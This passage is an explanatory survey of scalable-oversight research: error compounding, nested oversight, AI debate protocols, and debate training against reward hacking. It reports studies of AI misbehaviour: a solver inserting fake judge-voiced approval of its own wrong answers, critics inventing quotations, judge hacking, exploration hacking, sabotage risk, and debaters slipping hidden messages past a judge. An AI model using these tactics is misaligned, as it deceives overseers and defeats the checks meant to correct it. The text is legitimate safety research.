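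The training procedure could not correct such errors at higher levels, because people judged each higher-level summary only against the summaries it was based on. If a summary of one passage wrongly said that a character had died, a higher-level summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting people consult the book might help. The director should likewise be able to open the relevant pages of the tram report at every stage. Keeping the intermediate answers also lets her trace a doubtful claim back to its source.

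### How errors add up

Suppose the recommendation is sound only if ten separate judgements about the report are all correct. If each is 95% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% sure that all ten are correct, the director would need each judgement to be about 99.5% reliable.

She could ask three judges each question and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all ten answers are right 93% of the time. Or she could ask two judges and call in an expert only when they disagree. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the expert is always right, the final answer is wrong only when both judges are wrong. All ten answers are then right 98% of the time, and the expert settles only about one question per report.

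These gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose half of each judge's errors are shared, for example because a misleading chart fools everyone. Every judge is then wrong on 2.5% of questions, and adding more judges does not help on those questions.

| Procedure | All ten right, independent errors | All ten right, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 60% |
| Majority of three judges | 93% | 76% |
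| Two judges, with an expert for disagreements | 98% | 77% |

With shared errors, even an unlimited number of judges would get all ten right only 78% of the time. This is a serious concern when the judges are copies of one model or learned from similar data.

Random spot checks can reveal errors that judges share, because the checks include questions on which the judges agree. In this example, an expert would need to check about 110 answers on which the judges agree, from about a dozen reports, to have a 95% chance of finding a shared error. Spot checks do less to correct an individual report. If an expert checks a random three of a single judge's ten answers and corrects any mistakes, the chance that all ten are right rises only from 60% to 70%.

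Errors may also be linked between questions. All ten answers are right 95% of the time if the same misunderstanding makes them all wrong together, but only 50% of the time if no two errors ever occur together. The 60% figure also applies only when every judgement has to be right. If the director adds up ten cost estimates, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes grow as one system helps to train the next, or whether training can be set up to correct them.

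### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

Even perfect answers to the subquestions can lead to a wrong verdict. Wu and colleagues describe a model that was given only a short passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for a character's hand. The model summarised this as a proposal of marriage, but the full chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. They also point to details that become important only later, as in a mystery novel, and to themes built from hints that are each too small to include in a chapter summary.

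The tram report could have a similar problem. Suppose chapter 3 forecasts 40,000 passengers a day at a fare of €2, and chapter 9 calculates the revenue from 40,000 passengers at €3. Someone reviewing only one of these chapters might find nothing wrong with it, but fewer people would travel at the higher fare, so the revenue estimate is too high. The director could have an assistant list the assumptions in each chapter and compare the lists. She could also insert a contradiction between two distant chapters to see whether the procedure finds it. If it misses the contradiction, judging each chapter more accurately will not help.

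Wu and colleagues divided books by a fixed rule, and they suggest that a model could learn to divide them better. This might keep related passages together, but they doubt that it would solve the problem of scattered hints. It is still unclear which tasks can be divided well.

### Each generation supervising the next

The longest chains of judgement arise when one generation of AI systems supervises the next, which then supervises a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such *nested oversight* would succeed. They measured ability with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that calculates ratings from wins and losses. If the overseer has a rating of O at some task and the supervised system has a rating of S, then

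P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers fitted separate ratings for supervising and for evading supervision in four games, then related both to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. They assumed a model's rating in a game rises linearly with its general rating between two thresholds and is constant outside them. For the predictions, they assumed the linear rise continues for stronger models.

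In nested oversight, every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each gap in ability smaller but add more chances to fail. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. The overseer has a 50% chance of supervising a system with a general rating 400 points higher. With one intermediate generation, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, which gives 58% overall. With three intermediate generations, the overall chance falls to 52%. If the game favours neither side, direct supervision has a 9% chance, and adding an intermediate generation reduces it to 6%.

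Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game when the gap in general ratings is 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

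A debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with theirs. The estimates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to the 9% for a game that favours neither side. In all four games, success generally falls further as the gap in ability grows.

These percentages are extrapolated from single rounds of supervision, as the researchers did not train one generation under another. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although one missed fault could make later supervision worse. It also assumes that a successfully supervised system becomes a trustworthy overseer. The models misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and the games were simple. Many of the hidden backdoors, for instance, would have been obvious to a person. The percentages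 are therefore poor forecasts for real systems. A city that plans to use one report checker to train its successor should test each new checker on newly planted errors before relying on it.

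## Debate before a weaker judge

When the checker objects to a passage in the tram report, the transport director may be unable to tell whether the objection is fair. One remedy is to have a second system argue against the checker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

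### A debate about tram costs

Suppose the report concludes that the first tram design fits the city's budget of €920 million. System A defends this conclusion and system B disputes it.

1. A divides the cost into €500 million for track, €250 million for trams and €150 million for stations and depots, a total of €900 million.
2. B disputes the €250 million. A replies that the city needs 50 trams at €5 million each.
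3. B disputes the 50 trams. A replies that a tram has to leave every 2 minutes and a round trip takes 100 minutes.
4. B disputes the 100 minutes and points to the timetable in the appendix, which gives 120.

The director opens the appendix and finds that B is right. The city would need 60 trams, which cost €300 million and bring the total to €950 million. She has checked some simple arithmetic and one line of a timetable. She did not have to judge the cost of track, because B was competing to win and did not dispute it.

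If A's conclusion and supporting statements had all been true, A could have answered each objection with smaller true statements until the director could check one herself. A false conclusion must rest on at least one false statement if each step of the breakdown is valid, so B can challenge a false statement at each level until they reach one the director can check. A debate that goes four levels deep, with every statement splitting into three, has 81 possible end points, but the director checks only one.

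### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They assume a judge who works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can check answers to questions in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. With debate, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

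PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A short list of moves doesn't prove this, since a winning plan needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. But if two perfect players play the game, the judge only needs to know the rules and see who wins. Most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

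The result assumes that each debater always finds its best argument, however much computation that takes, and that the judge decides the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues left open whether people and real tasks come close enough to these conditions. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Competing agents can therefore pick out informative evidence, but these agents could only show the judge real pixels, whereas a language model can also make things up.

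A judge who randomly misjudges 5% of last steps will reach the wrong verdict about 5% of the time. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous, because a debater can steer towards them. If the director predictably misjudges one statement in 100, there is a 56% chance that she would misjudge at least one of the 81 end points. A dishonest B that knew her weaknesses could dispute true statements until the debate reached such an end point. Exploiting a judge in this way is called *judge hacking*.

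Debate also relies much more on a single check than other kinds of review do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who checks one AI system's claims and sometimes makes mistakes. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a timetable has 1,000 entries and one is wrong. The director would have to check 950 entries at random to have a 95% chance of finding it. If she also wrongly sees a fault in 1% of correct entries, she will almost certainly reject a perfect timetable. In a debate, an opponent who knows which entry is wrong can name it, so she needs only one check, but her verdict then depends entirely on that check. People may not be reliable enough for this. The paper cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges spotted some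 invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the tram debate, B knew which statement was false, but real debaters may not. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found this problem in 2020, in work that included debates between people, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes how debaters on the wrong side could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents had no simple way to refute. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find.

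For example, A might defend the report's passenger forecast with a simulation that depends on 1,000 assumptions. B knows that such forecasts usually turn out too high, but can't tell which assumption is wrong. If only one is wrong, and B disputes an assumption at random, A can defend it 999 times out of 1,000. Letting B win by claiming that there must be a flaw somewhere would not help, because B could make the same claim about a long argument that is correct. The PSPACE result avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw.

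*Cross-examination* makes it harder for a debater to change its story. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes how a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, with the judge seeing the answers. Suppose A counts only seats when it argues that the trams will be comfortable, but includes standing room when it argues that 50 trams are enough. B can ask the earlier copy what A meant by "capacity". The copy has no access to A's later argument, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. In theory, with optimal play, cross-examination extends debate to the class NEXP, which includes questions whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long. It doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the earlier copy can't locate the flaw either.

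*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes a form of debate in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time and a dishonest one gains no advantage from using exponentially more. This requires debater A to write out its reasoning as a procedure in which every step is either mechanical or a human judgement.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version for human judgements that vary. At each step, A states the probability that the result is "yes". Both debaters then supply random numbers, which together determine the result according to that probability, so neither can choose it. B can stop the debate at any step to dispute A's probability. The verifier repeats the disputed step many times and rules against A if the stated probability is too far off. If B never objects, the last result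 is the verdict.

The verifier therefore examines at most one step, however long the procedure is. But the protocol's formula requires about 20 million repetitions of that step, even in a favourable case where shifting the probability of every human judgement by one percentage point shifts the probability of the final result by at most one point. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer repetitions, but a model that imitates human judgement would probably still have to supply most of the answers. An honest debater must also be able to write out the whole procedure. If an argument branches into more parts than anyone could write out, a flaw in one of them can still go undetected.

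*Prover–estimator debate* is an attempt to handle such arguments. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the simulation example, it might give each of the 1,000 assumptions a 99.9% chance of being right, which means only a 37% chance that all of them are right if they are independent. The protocol's designers chose rewards intended to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

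This protocol requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not change the overall conclusion. The simulation isn't stable. If each assumption had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that they all were would be 90%, but an estimator could hardly tell 99.99% from 99.9%, which would make the overall chance much lower. Adding up 1,000 cost items is more stable, because a small error in one item barely changes the total. For unstable questions the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to show that the questions that matter are stable. Prover–estimator debate also lacks the protection against shifting definitions that cross-examination provides.

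### What a safety case would also need

A sound debate protocol is only part of an argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for example for 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The company would have to establish four claims:

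- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
- Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps that share small.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The claim about training could fail if a model avoids certain arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They list several ideas for detecting it but no reliable method, which they consider a major gap.

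Good play produces correct answers only if the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments and the human judgements behind it are free of large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet. Some true claims may also be impossible to defend step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may recognise a promising project without being able to prove that it is promising.

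To test the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues assume the agent uses its errors to do as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% are bad, the company must show that ten actions, chosen to work together, could not do serious damage. The argument therefore applies only where a few errors are tolerable, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make it convincingly.

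### Debates about hidden texts

After the physics debates, several experiments with human judges used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories from Anthropic's sandwiching experiment. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer these questions.

Longer debates gave better results when only the debaters could read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters argue freely and quote from the text, while the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for a single answer. They assigned the expert a wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates, and many of their mistakes in consultancies happened because the expert had obscured the relevant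 evidence.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, again with stories the judges could not read. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, stronger models made the judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with a strong consultant more often, whether or not it was right.

Much of this advantage may come from the hidden text, because a debater can quote a decisive sentence that the judge could not have found herself. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge debates between stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. In another version, one model chose which answer to defend. Adding an opponent made the judges more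 accurate when that model had chosen the wrong answer and less accurate when it had chosen the right one, with no consistent gain overall.

Hiding a text from the judge reasonably imitates the director's position, since she has no time to read 200 pages. It is weaker evidence about whether debate would help her with a technical argument that she has read in full and doesn't understand. Beating consultancy is also a low standard in these experiments. The consultant is assigned a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time, but a real system might be right far more often.

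### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding information or requiring any model to defend a false answer. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution, and a critic chose whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic.

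They scored the judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for correct solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's approvals that are right and the share of correct solutions it approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict.

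| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

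With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points but remained statistically significant. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking it. No pair had only one of these two conditions, so the experiment does not show how much each matters. With only five pairs, the pattern could also reflect general differences in ability.

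Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones barely changed. When Elasky and colleagues left out the arguments after the critic's opening statement, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For judging finished work of this kind, one independent critique therefore did as well as a full debate and cost less.

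An overseer can check for both conditions before she relies on a critic. On problems with known answers, she can compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's accuracy without the critic. She can then read some of the judge's verdicts to see whether the judge tests the critic's objections or only repeats them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually come to a debate with an opinion, often that the AI system is probably right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a language model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model answered three of the four correctly.

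Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking with the model. They would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an analysis the researchers had not planned, it helped when the model was wrong. Those cases matter most to an overseer, so the result deserves a proper test.

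More time and internet access did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 people each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for up to about 20 minutes. Those who also received a list of research questions from the model were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

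Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from participants relying on themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy will stop helping once models can correctly answer every question the participants can.

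*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller form of debate on 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

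After debate, the number of people who answered correctly rose from 38 of 92 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%), a statistically significant increase. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The increase is less impressive given that participants began about 9 points below the 50% that guessing would give. Their accuracy would have risen by that much even if the debates had only confused them into guessing. The final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is not clearly better than chance. Nor is it clearly better than the final accuracy after consultancy. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of small groups by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. It did not improve further when people discussed the debate before answering again.

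Language models responded less consistently. The table shows results for models that the researchers had not instructed to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, since one weaker model clearly improved. Most of the models were also more accurate than the human participants both before and after the debate, probably because they had seen the relevant facts in training, so debate could add little.

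Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and when the gap in ability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. They did not vary the gap deliberately, so this is still a guess. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. An overseer who wants to replace people with a cheaper model should test that particular model, since its accuracy could go up or down.

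Using several copies of one model may not be safer. When Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different beliefs and required them to agree on an answer, discussion reduced the share of correct group decisions from 49% to 44%. This drop did not occur when the copies voted separately.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

Debate can lead the transport director to evidence she can check. B might point to a page showing that the same forecasting method overestimated passenger numbers on two earlier tram lines. She can open the page, confirm the figures and trust the new forecast less. But neither debater can show her how many people will ride the trams in ten years. If that is the last point in dispute, she has nothing to check and can only choose the more convincing side.

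The director should therefore be able to leave a debate undecided. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities partly so that a judge who learned nothing useful could answer 50%. This works if a judge's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who had read debates gave correct answers 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time in the 28% of answers where they were most confident. The director could act on her confident verdicts and look for other evidence on the rest, but a quarter of the most confident answers in those experiments were still wrong.

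A debater can also win honestly while pursuing another aim. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is with true evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict, but also comes to believe something about the maintenance that nobody openly argued for or challenged.

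Holland and colleagues analyse this in doubly efficient debate, where A can shift each stated probability slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. Small enough shifts hardly affect A's chance of winning, but the information they carry adds up over the debate. In the favourable case that required 20 million repetitions, each shift has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points. The information would become substantial after roughly six million steps, although the theorem omits a constant factor that could change this figure considerably. The analysis includes no experiments, and persuasion through the choice of evidence in ordinary language might work much faster.

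As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B challenge a bias that persists over many steps, even if no single step is far enough off to dispute. With a window of 100 steps, the verifier can detect a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest it could detect from one step, but it has to do more checking. This would not stop a debater from using a single true but slanted fact at the right moment. The director could ask B to object to misleading emphasis as well as false statements, but she would then have to judge whether the selection of evidence is fair.

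## Training a system on a judge's score, with and without a critic

Elasky and colleagues compared judges with and without a critic, but their models had not been trained to win the judge's approval. In RLAIF, the judge's verdict is the reward, so the policy learns to write whatever the judge accepts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a critic alongside the policy keeps the judge's verdicts accurate.

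### A weaker judge grades a stronger solver

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model graded a stronger one. A company would be in a similar position if it used its current model to train the next.

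In the baseline, the policy acts only as a solver. It writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes an objection before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each training step updates the policy on both roles.

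In a post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they keep only the solver's first answer. They use the critic to make the reward more accurate, so they don't mind if it argues unfairly, as long as the solver improves.

### What the solver learned without a critic

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, as in the over-optimisation curves for reward models. The judge's Matthews coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts matched the answer key, also fell. The judge had not changed, but the solver had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

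For example, it added remarks approving of its own solution, written in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next, followed by any of the first seven letters that were left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It added that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow. The judge repeated the assumption and accepted the answer. But letter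 9 might already have been typed, or it might arrive after some of the leftover letters have been typed. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible set of leftover letters gives 704.

### Two points at the peak, and more afterwards

With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table compares the best accuracy on problems held out from training.

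| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly how much the policy could have gained from a perfect judge. This training beat the baseline by 4.67 points before rounding, and debate beat it by 2.11, so Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.11/4.67).

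This percentage is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. The intervals in the table are compatible with values from roughly 15% to 75%. Even that range is too narrow, because the analysis treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

The judge's stability matters more than the two points. The researchers used the answer key to find each peak, but a developer would not have one on the tasks that need this kind of oversight. If she trains on the judge alone, she can't tell when to stop, and she loses more accuracy the longer she trains past the peak. With a critic, she loses little accuracy by stopping too late. Training is slower with a critic, though, because only half of each batch trains the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

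The researchers do not know exactly why the critic protected the judge. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to the baseline or worse, so they conclude that the critic and solver have to train together. A version that allowed draws also did no better than the baseline.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic's reward depends only on votes against the solver, so it can be rewarded for attacking correct solutions as well as wrong ones. One version of its prompt instructed it to be an honest broker and to confirm solutions that were right. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was right. A second prompt, which instructed it to make the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

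The trained critic pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

With no limit on length, the critic wrote longer critiques, which tended to convince the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. This would be expected if right and wrong solutions both received almost no reward, because the solver could no longer learn from the difference.

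Limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, through the prompt and a penalty for exceeding the limit, prevented the collapse. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy held up. The researchers did not report a successful run with a longer limit. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. But a short limit also restrains honest critics, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain.

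Another experiment suggests that a critic can recognise errors without being able to convince the judge of them. The researchers used the answer key to train a critic against a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

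Two simpler ideas did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. The policy exploited this judge faster because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check individually. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format made the problems harder to solve.

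### Weakening the judge further

The researchers then turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. In the baseline, the policy quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the solver's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With both, accuracy almost matched what the solver had reached with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, which was already resisting exploitation.

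The debates got worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, so the extra round still improved the verdicts.

The researchers also told the solver to deceive the judge with a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since training overrode the honest critic's instructions just as readily. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change.

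### Why other experiments reached different results

Researchers have been training AI debaters for only a short time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used questions about stories that the judge could not read and assigned each debater an answer to defend. It found a small but significant link between a model's skill at winning debates and how much its debates helped the judge. Training a single advocate helped less. The judge heard only one side, so it could not compare arguments, and there was no opponent to expose the advocate's tricks.

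*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments with hidden stories, describes the single advocate as a stand-in for RLHF. Kenton and colleagues used a more realistic baseline because they compared debate with the training method it would replace, in which the solver chooses its own answer. They also measured whether the solver gave better answers, which a more accurate judge does not guarantee.

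In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and their result seems to show the opposite. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Their critic had no tight word limit, which probably explains much of the difference, since the DeepMind critic also learned to win this way when its length was unrestricted.

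It is harder to explain why accuracy rose for Wells and colleagues but collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a limit. A solver can keep improving under a judge that is too harsh, as long as right answers still earn more than wrong ones. Suppose right answers earn 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6, and a hostile critic lowers these scores to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge rejects most right answers, but they still earn 0.3 more than wrong ones. This difference disappears only when the critic wins almost every time.

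The tasks differed too. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and suggest that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) for this reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the policy learning to work within that limit, which it could do even with a poor reward.

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate in 2026 without training any model. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge gave every combination a probability that the solution was right. They could then calculate which solution a best-of-n procedure would select, and vary n separately for the solver and the critic. In the strictest version, the procedure picks the solution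 that scores highest after its most damaging critique:

selected solution = the one with the largest value of [lowest judge's score over its critiques]

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to more favourable judgements but less accurate solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal increased accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference on average, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that the critic needs training.

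The amount of optimisation could explain this. Picking the best of 10 solutions gives a policy with a KL divergence of only 1.4 from the starting policy, and picking among solutions to one question is not a way to find a trick that works on every question. A solver in training has many more chances to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

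Selecting the harshest critique should help when that critique finds a real flaw. Suppose one solution scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 after three critiques, and another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. The minimum is the better guide if the 0.2 came from a real counterexample, but not if it came from a false objection, in which case the average is better. A follow-up comment on the experiment reported that averaging over several critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest one added little except on programming with rebuttals.

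The results for single questions fit this explanation. Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the best critics could calculate a counterexample, and hurt on one where none could. But a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation. One program used a faulty formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. For a network with a centre and two ends, the formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because a walk from the centre takes one step to an end, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other end. The winning critique claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct fell to zero.

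### Making the judge answer first

Instead of adding a critic, a developer could also change how the judge works. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model wrote answers to school mathematics problems, judged them without an answer key, and trained on the ones it accepted. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

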